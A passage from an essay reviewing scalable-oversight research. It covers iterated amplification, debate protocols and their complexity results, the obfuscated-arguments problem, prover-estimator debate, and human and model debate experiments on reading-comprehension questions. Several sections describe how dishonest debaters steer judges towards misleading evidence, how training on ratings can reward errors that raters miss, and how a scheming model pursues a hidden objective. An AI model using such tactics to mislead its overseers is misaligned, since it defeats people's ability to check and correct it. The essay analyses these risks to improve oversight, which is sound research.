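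This gives defenders of long-document tests only weak grounds to argue that novels already provide practice on competence gaps, because readers are most likely to disagree about the claims that take the most interpretive skill. Researchers can establish whether a character died, but to decide whether she admires her rival, they may have to choose which reader to believe. They then lose the reliable ground truth that made novels attractive.

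### How weak the evidence is

Success on novels is weak evidence that a method works against competence gaps if a method that fails against them would probably succeed on novels too. Suppose, for illustration, that a method has a 30% chance of working against competence gaps, and that it has a 90% chance of passing the novel test if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Passing the test then raises the 30% to about 39%, while failing lowers it to about 10%. With these numbers, a pass is weak evidence and a failure is fairly strong evidence, so critics can accept that novels help to eliminate bad methods.

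The 60% matters most here, and honest models can raise it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly choose the right answer, this judge would score very well without exercising any oversight. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' readers rated 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, so a rater who approved every claim without opening the book would have agreed with them 91% of the time.

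Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that would expose this judge. It compares how strongly the judge believes a model arguing for the true answer with how strongly the judge believes it when it argues for the false one:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Each p is the judge's probability for the answer the model is defending. If a judge always believes the model, p is 1 in both cases and the measure is zero. Researchers could adapt this to novels by planting false claims in some summaries. The test would still rely on a simulation. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues admit the same of their own benchmark, which works only if current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

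The 2021 summariser was probably not trying to hide errors, but training on ratings can still reward errors that raters miss, as the robotic hand showed. Hubinger thought that a good overseer could mostly avoid being fooled by the training process itself, but that if a model is actively trying to trick the tools for inspecting it, "we've already lost". He was talking about tools for looking inside models. If the same holds for human raters, oversight is most useful before a model starts deceiving anyone, and a test on a model that isn't trying to deceive is less unrealistic than critics suggest.

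Critics are right that none of these conditions need hold for a system beyond human understanding, but this shows only that the conditions could fail together. A person who cannot follow a system's reasoning as a whole might still recognise a particular error when someone points to it and explains it well. Whether people can do this is an empirical question, and the answer largely determines how useful practice on novels is.

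## The reply that hard reasoning can be split into easy steps

Defenders of long-document tests can reply that many competence gaps are really effort gaps. The layman cannot judge the thirty-page proof as written, but mathematicians leave out steps that other mathematicians can supply. Someone could put those steps back until each line follows from earlier ones by a rule the layman can apply. He could then check the proof himself, though if every page grew to 1,000 pages, he would have 30,000 pages to check. At two minutes a page, that would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

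If all hard reasoning can be split into easy steps, tests that use novels model the right problem, and the overseer of a superhuman system is in the same position as a rater in those tests, with much more to read. The reply works only if hard reasoning breaks into steps a person can judge. Because nobody will read every step, someone must also be able to direct that person to the ones that matter.

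Much research on oversight has started from the hope that hard reasoning can be split into easy steps. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes wanting every answer people rely on to rest ultimately on something a human fully understood. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) recall hoping to verify anything a model has learned if there is an argument for it that humans can understand, even one far too large to read, but their experiments made them doubt that they could.

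### A large team of copies of one person

Researchers call the general idea factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks, each of which they can solve in a manageable time. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned it into a training method called iterated amplification.

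The method starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of X and uses the replies to answer the original question. X then learns to imitate the answers H produces with the copies' help. At first X replies at random, so H can answer only what H could have answered alone. Once X has learned to answer those questions, H can delegate them and attempt slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn.

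If all goes well, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". For example, if every question splits into three, after ten rounds one answer draws on 59,049 (3¹⁰) questions that H could have answered unaided.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with two competing designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, and those split again. H can handle long documents in the same way, asking about the risks of a hundred-page design without reading all of it, as long as the questions eventually concern isolated facts on particular pages.

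The researchers tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where one of 64 items ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. Forty repetitions are the same as twenty followed by twenty more, so one hard question becomes two easier ones. On all five problems, the model learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

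However, that procedure was a hand-written program, not a person. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The smallest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, were also answered automatically and correctly. The experiments showed that a model can learn from a decomposition when it is good and its smallest questions are all answered correctly, but both conditions are in dispute here.

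The method needs the team to do only slightly better than one member, so X can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10% better than one copy. But a large team of laymen mainly has more time than one layman, and none of its members can read an X-ray. A defender might reply that the team could work through a radiology textbook one page at a time. Nobody knows whether a team can learn a skill when each member sees only one page.

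### Halving a dispute ten times

Debate reduces the work of searching a large argument because the judge follows only one path through it, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei explain in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, have read a table of 1,024 numbers, and a judge wants to know the sum. The true sum is 50,000, but Alice claims 50,007. The judge asks her for the sum of each half of the table, and she gives 24,900 for the first 512 entries and 25,107 for the rest. The judge adds these and gets 50,007, so if Alice's total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller sums must be wrong too. Bob says the second one is wrong.

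Alice now has to give sums for entries 513 to 768 and 769 to 1,024. The judge adds them, Bob picks one, and they continue. The disputed range halves each time, shrinking from 1,024 entries to 1 after ten halvings. Alice is then committed to entry 700 being 58. The judge looks at entry 700, sees 51 and declares Bob the winner.

The judge has done ten additions and looked at one entry, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Doubling the table adds only one round. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could have picked any range and the last entry would still have matched her claim. The judge doesn't need to trust either of them, but Bob needs to know which half is wrong.

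Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below some very large number. With 100-digit numbers, the count is far beyond any computer, but about 330 halvings reduce the dispute to whether one number is prime, which a computer can check quickly. The reply is about cases like this, where the judge could do each part of the task but would need longer than the age of the universe to do them all.

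They also proved how far debate can extend an idealised judge. The judge is a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI can give the judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can handle NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. With a debate, the correct answer is yes exactly when

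∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further reply (x₂), and so on until the judge rules in her favour. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE. That class contains everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, but most computer scientists believe it is.

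Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. They still think it suggests that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' abilities would be the only practical limit. They did not know whether people are above that threshold.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read. In their version of debate, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation of s steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. They show that the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the input for essentially every problem that debate can decide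 efficiently.

This is a strong result about effort. Each step combines two bits using a simple logical rule such as AND or OR, so no step is too hard for the judge.

### The same dispute about X-rays

Suppose the 1,024 numbers were instead 1,024 chest X-rays, and the question was how many show a tumour. Alice says 137 and Bob disagrees. Alice states how many tumours each half contains, the judge adds the two figures, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After ten halvings, they disagree about a single X-ray, which the judge does not know how to read.

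The ten additions are all correct, but the verdict depends on the eleventh step. If the judge is right about such an X-ray 55% of the time, they will be right about Alice's total 55% of the time. Splitting the task has removed nearly all of the effort part, A(∞) − A(b), but has not changed the competence part, E − A(∞).

The judge could do worse than by guessing. If Alice is honest and Bob isn't, Bob can choose the healthy X-ray that a layman is most likely to mistake for a diseased one. The judge will then be less accurate in the debate than on the average X-ray.

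As the debate about the X-ray continues, Bob might point to a pale patch with a ragged edge, and Alice might say that a rib crosses a blood vessel there. The judge can see whether the edge is ragged, but also has to know how much ragged edges matter. A radiologist may have learned this from thousands of images without being able to state a rule. Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that a judge can check the use of a concept they don't understand if the rules for using it are mechanical, but that people often reason with concepts they cannot formalise.

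The reply is more convincing in mathematics. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to whether an object called the free functor is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique. But Alice says that the proof makes its first mistake when it concludes that the free functor is unique too. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this conclusion follows from what Alice has accepted, so Alice loses. She cannot go back and dispute an earlier statement, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

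Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and did not know whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. A judge might also follow any three statements in a row but lose track of a debate a hundred statements long. A computer can check proofs written in a formal language, but no such language exists for interpreting chest X-rays.

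### Errors that neither debater can find

The reply depends on a person being able to judge the steps and on someone being able to find the step that matters. The X-rays cast doubt on the first condition, and Barnes and Christiano found problems with the second.

The researchers had people play both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to cheat. Some debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know what the debater had said since. That made it hard to change meanings halfway through. But one tactic, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem, defeated every rule they tried.

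Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has no factor above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these is false but can't tell which. Bob could find the wrong half in the dispute over the table by adding up 512 numbers, but here he would need to be able to factor RSA-2048, because about a thousand correct choices in a row would lead him to a factor.

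The dishonest debater can copy the honest one's complaint. When the honest debater presents the proof that the quick test works, the dishonest debater says that the proof contains a mistake but that he can't locate it. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doubts. Every step in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

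Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a debater picks a substantive claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After ten such claims, a debater defending a wrong answer will have asserted about five false ones, and may not know which ones are false.

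Honest arguments on the same questions also became long and fragile. Two had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. The debaters often disagreed only slightly about the smallest claims, by at most something like 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. The researchers thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

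This considerably weakens the PSPACE result, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins, so debate loses most of its advantage over direct judging.

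They also doubt that hard reasoning can always be split usefully. An expert can often be justified in being 90% confident without being able to write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layman can check step by step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning compact, and the expert may trust them from experience rather than from an argument based on simpler principles. A radiologist who had to break a diagnosis into steps for laymen could produce something so long and so unlike the original reasoning that the radiologist could no longer find a mistake in it.

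### Betting on where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and a person judges the final round. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named the right direction.

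If Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to about 1 point. Alice would have won an ordinary debate because Bob couldn't find the false subclaim, but she loses this one because she can't find a flaw in his probabilities.

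The researchers compare this to code review. A reviewer may not find the bug but can often say which parts look risky and ask for tests. If the code is so tangled that nobody understands it, including its author, the author cannot show that the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable.

They prove that an honest Bob can on average match a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

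For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, however the errors are correlated. By contrast, a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 1,000, so even a 0.01% chance of error in each step can give the conclusion a 10% chance of changing.

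Stability also determines how many debates training takes. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, with q subclaims per round and d rounds, he would catch a single flaw about once in qᵈ debates. The new rules give a useful signal after roughly ρᵈ debates. With ten subclaims, three rounds and ρ = 2, that means about 8 debates instead of 1,000. But when every subclaim has to be right, ρ equals q and the advantage disappears.

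So the assumption excludes the layman's proof, where one bad step on page nineteen ruins the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use the new rules for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The rules favour rejecting an unstable argument, whether or not it is true. That is safer than accepting lies, but people may be unable to use some correct answers that both debaters know.

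The guarantees also hold only on average, not for every question. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure that requires the right answers in advance, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob. The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which three of the researchers found and corrected. Most importantly for the critics' objection, the new rules do not help the judge read the decisive X-ray, although they make it less important for Bob to find it. The last round relies on a human verdict, which the theory assumes is correct.

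### Experiments on splitting up a task

The theory leaves open whether splitting works in practice. Ought (2020), a non-profit that studied factored cognition, tested splitting on arguments about film reviews. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about a review. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible.

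Participants could not tell true claims from false ones better than chance when they had no supporting argument to check. They did better than chance across a range of settings when a claim had one or two levels of supporting argument, because arguments for false claims sometimes contained a step that looked implausible in isolation. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

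Ought's experiment supports the reply a little, because it shows that people who see only fragments can catch errors in a text that none of them has read in full. But it was a kind of hidden-text experiment, since the participants could presumably have understood the reviews if Ought had let them read the whole thing. It tested whether people can still judge well when the task is split up, not whether splitting it can make up for a skill they lack.

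*Solving math problems by relay* describes a related attempt, in which people took turns working on problems for a few minutes each. In a discussion of the relay, one participant recalled a problem about primes that needed a fast primality test. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but they still had to know how to program. Splitting the problem therefore reduced the time and context needed, but not the skill.

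Splitting also gives mistakes more chances to occur. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, had GPT-3 evaluate arithmetic expressions nested inside one another, either in one go or one step at a time:

| Levels of nesting | Correct, one step at a time | Correct, in one go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% |

Working in steps helped at every level, and at three levels it made GPT-3 more than ten times as accurate. More than four in five of its answers at those three levels were still wrong, because a single mistake ruins the result. GPT-3 is obsolete and newer models make mistakes much less often, but longer chains require a lower error rate at each step. An argument with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of containing no errors.

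In arithmetic, each step at least has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the others. Prose can't always be split into steps like that, as the invented marriage proposal in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice* showed.

### Steps on which experts disagree

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues challenged the idea that splitting a hard question eventually produces easy ones. They were writing about plans to have AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. At the end of such a project, someone has to estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. That question is too large to answer directly, so an overseer would naturally split it up.

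One subquestion might be how much people can learn about the next system from an experiment on a model deliberately built to misbehave. Answering it takes judgement. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear, correct answer to each of the smallest questions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of them. The history of science gives some support to their doubt about this assumption. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and it took experiments and a new theory, rather than careful individual judgement, to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not get the same chance to correct itself, because deploying a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake.

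They accept that splitting is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, and they say it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research. But making each subtask only slightly easier to judge may not be enough. If a sound safety assessment depends on ten subtasks and a reviewer is right about each 90% of the time, the reviewer will wrongly find fault with at least one about 65% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. In debate, the judge avoids this problem by giving only one verdict, but a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards the subtask the judge is most likely to get wrong.

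Combining the answers is also difficult. It looked trivial in the example of summing 1,024 numbers because the judge only had to add. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system is not scheming. If each paper independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, all ten are wrong about once in ten million times. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, they are all wrong at least one time in twenty. A reviewer could check every paper competently and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

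Prover-estimator debate deals with part of this, because Bob can state how likely the subclaims are to be true or false together. But with ten papers, he has to assign probabilities to 1,024 combinations, and the proven bound on the computation he needs contains a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. He also has to know about the shared assumption. Overseers could instead ask an AI to choose a few key papers, but they would be trusting its judgement about which papers matter.

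The reply therefore holds only for some kinds of reasoning. If people can check the answers to the smallest steps, as in arithmetic, formal proofs and the plots of novels, a competence gap can be a very large effort gap, provided that someone can find the disputed step. But if experts still disagree about a step after taking all the time they want, splitting the reasoning has only moved the competence gap to a smaller question. The nearest equivalent in a novel is a question such as whether the narrator of *Yellowface* admires her rival.

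## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the text

Most early debate experiments used questions that any careful reader of the text can answer, rather than questions on which experts disagree. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection about stories and articles that Bowman and colleagues also used. To make the judge depend on the debaters, the researchers either limited the judge's time with the text or hid it completely.

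### Questions that skimming does not answer

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three quarters of them are stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, and most of those stories are science fiction.

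Two groups then tried each question. Five people had 45 seconds, during 40 of which they could skim the text or search it for keywords. Three to five others read the text at their own pace. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 questions and labelled about half of them hard, because most of the people with the time limit got them wrong. When three new readers without a time limit answered a sample of the hard questions, their majority answer was right 89% of the time.

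A hard question in QuALITY is therefore an effort gap almost by construction. In the earlier notation, A(t) is below 50% at 45 seconds and close to 90% after the hour or so people took to read a text and answer all twenty questions about it.

Julian Michael, who ran one of the main debate experiments, explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* why researchers settled on long texts. They want a sandwiching experiment that they can repeat whenever they change the rules of the debate, but Michael calls it "quite difficult" to find settings for one. With a story, anyone can play the expert after reading it or the non-expert without reading it.

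Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on QuALITY's long stories, which the judge could not see, partly because an earlier setup had failed. In that setup, GPT-4 debated exam questions before a weaker model, Claude 2, with nothing hidden from the judge, and debate brought no improvement. Debaters on these questions also tended to concede when told to defend a wrong answer, probably because developers had trained them to be honest. A long story has enough ambiguous passages to make a wrong answer defensible. QuALITY became the standard test partly because debate worked on it and failed elsewhere, so success on QuALITY is weak evidence about debate in general.

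### Judges with 90 seconds or five minutes

The first experiments gave the judge the story, but only briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) say in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* that debate might help with technical text that requires expertise and with long text in which the answer is slow to find. They chose to study long text.

Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They always had the whole story, sometimes with just the extracts and sometimes with the arguments as well. They could click on an extract to go to its place in the story.

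In the largest group of questions, the extracts raised the judges' accuracy slightly, from 68% with the story alone to 73%. With the arguments as well, it was 72%, no better than with the extracts alone.

The two writers had not seen each other's arguments, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired ten writers to add counter-arguments. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32, and had five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

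A lack of reading time doesn't seem to explain these results. In the first experiment, judges who saw arguments typically answered after 57 of their 90 seconds, and giving pilot judges 120 seconds made almost no difference. Mistrust may partly explain the results, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after some proved misleading.

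### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Both debaters read the story, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, estimated the probability of each answer after each round, and decided when to stop.

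If a debate went on long enough, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story. At 500 characters of quotations a round, that would take about 55 rounds for an average story. To discourage long debates, the researchers gave each judge a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives each of the two answers 50% at the start and stops there scores −1, and one who is immediately certain of the right answer scores 0. If a judge gives the right answer 80%, another round has to raise that to about 83% to offset the penalty.

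Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. In consultancy, where the lone consultant had twice as much space per round as each debater, judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time in its debates and 80% of the time in its consultancies. GPT-4 offered few new quotations and often repeated old ones. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, whereas human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

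Michael and colleagues made several changes at once to the design of the earlier experiments. Their debaters were experienced, the judge could question them, and a debate could always continue for another round, so a debater could never count on a lie going unanswered. The researchers also suspect that the earlier judges could learn so much by skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments. Their experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

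A few months later, Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Neither the 21 human judges nor the models that judged in a parallel test saw the stories.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
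|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues calculate the share of the gap a method closes by dividing the judge's gain by the gain from having the full story. For the model judges, debate closed (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63% of the gap. The same calculation for people gives up to 97%, but this figure is less reliable because the 60% baseline came from a separate set of 24 questions and the 89% full-story accuracy came from the readers who tested QuALITY, not from these judges.

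The models used as debaters in these experiments are long obsolete. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The results from human judges are probably less outdated, since people read much as they did in 2023, although today's models may be better at misleading them.

### What a verified quotation supplies

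A judge who has not seen the story can check very little of what the debaters say. Khan and colleagues used software that searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marked exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. They point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

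An exact match shows that a quote appears in the story, but not who says it, whether that character is lying, or whether the next page contradicts it. If the next page does contradict it, the opponent in a debate has a reason to quote that page.

One question that Parrish and colleagues used concerns an alien ship that has captured some humans. The judge has to decide whether the ship mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters pursuing them. The writer defending the bounty-hunter answer quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and adds that bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, but it fits both answers. The opponent then quotes another line from the ship, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you," which anyone who reads it can see counts against the bounty-hunter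 answer.

A lone consultant defending the bounty hunters would leave that line out. The judge could ask whether the ship says anything else about its masters, but could not tell an honest "no" from a dishonest one. Khan and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that judges got wrong and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

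### Debate as a search for the right passage

Debate may work in these experiments mainly because the debaters find evidence for the judge. The judge reads well and needs only to be shown the right passage, and both debaters have the story and are trying to win.

QuALITY's questions seem to suit a search for short passages. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, includes 202 questions about 20 QuALITY stories and reports that most questions in QuALITY can be answered by extracting paragraphs from the text. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average, or fewer than 200 words.

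Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotations by giving a model judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly.

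Rebuttals seem to add little. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote simultaneously, so in a one-round debate neither could answer the other, yet model judges were at their most accurate after only one or two rounds. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes follow-up work in which researchers trained the debaters and the judge. The results are in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also reports a "double consultancy", where the judge reads a case for each answer but the two advocates do not reply to each other:

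| Protocol | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, adding a second consultant accounts for nearly all of debate's advantage over one consultant. On the harder questions it accounts for 5.3 of the 9 points, so the exchange between debaters may matter more there. But judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

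The search account also explains why skill had opposite effects on the judge's accuracy in debate and consultancy. When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, partly by having them choose from more drafts, the judge became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Skill helps a debater with the right answer find the decisive passage, but a consultant with the wrong answer uses it to steer the judge away from that passage.

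If debate helps judges mainly by finding evidence, it should help much less when they have the text. Parrish and colleagues' results fit this prediction, because judges did better with a few extracts added to the story than with the story alone, and adding arguments didn't help further. Kenton and colleagues found that every model they tested as a judge, including the weakest, did better with the article than with a debate about it. Elasky and colleagues also conclude from the earlier experiments that some of debate's gains come from retrieving evidence, not from better verification.

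This isn't conclusive, because the arguments in Parrish and colleagues' experiments may have been less useful than those of trained debaters. The amount of evidence can't fully explain debate's advantage, since human consultants showed the judge more of the story (5.8%) than the debaters did, and the judge was still less accurate. The advantage seems to come from having an opponent choose some of the passages.

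Finding a single sentence is not always enough either. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, so their judges had to combine passages or rely on a debater's account of how they fit together. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Still, the judges mostly did ordinary reading, and the evidence favours the search account overall.

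### Effort gaps that the experiments did and did not test

A search for evidence helps in an effort gap because a judge who is short of time mainly needs to know which page to read. Khan and colleagues capped each transcript at 900 words. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read that in under four minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for a 5,000-word story. Judges were nearly as accurate as people who had read the whole story. AI debaters do the rest of the reading, which is inexpensive compared with a person's time.

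When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Many of the mistakes were probably slips by individual judges, since combining answers cannot correct an error that every judge makes. Some may instead have come from the debaters, if judges saw debates of different quality on the same question.

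Only Parrish and colleagues gave people a real effort gap, and their debates failed. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues hid the text from judges. Which design is closer to the problem of checking a work of fiction depends on the work's length. In five minutes, a judge can read a quarter of a 5,000-word story but only about 1% of a 100,000-word novel. For a novel, showing the judge only quotations is a fair approximation, except that a real judge could also read the text around each quotation.

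None of these experiments combined a very long text, a debate and a judge who can look up any page. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work when the debaters must draw on far more evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. By the halving argument, the amount the judge has to read might grow slowly with the length of the text, but the experiments could not test this because their stories were all about the same length.

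The experiments also started from a question and two answers, one of them correct. Someone checking a summary of a novel has to think of the question first, so no debate will start about a character the summary leaves out. This limits how far the results apply, even to novels.

Khan and colleagues hardly tested competence gaps, because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This gave them a reliable ground truth but excluded disputes of interpretation like the one about *Yellowface*.

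The debaters defended wrong answers only because the researchers told them to. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, since the models they used had training that encourages honesty. Human debaters were better liars than GPT-4, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

Both teams also say that their debaters' advantage was access to a text, not greater skill. Michael and colleagues worry in particular about expert intuition, which may be hard to express briefly. The radiologist's sense of how much a ragged edge matters may be an example. A debater could show the judge the X-ray and verify that it is the right one, but could not quote a passage from it that tells the judge how to read it.

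## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but lacks the skill

Debate helped judges who hadn't read the story largely because the debaters showed them the relevant passages. A judge who has all the material but doesn't understand it needs a different kind of help. Researchers have used exam questions, computer programs, visual puzzles and claims about science to test whether the same methods provide that help.

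Bowman and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they offered people with each kind of gap the same help: a chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. On the five-minute QuALITY questions, the model had the full text of the story, and participants could search the text themselves or ask the model about it. On the untimed MMLU exam questions, they could consult only the model.

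| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Five-minute reading questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
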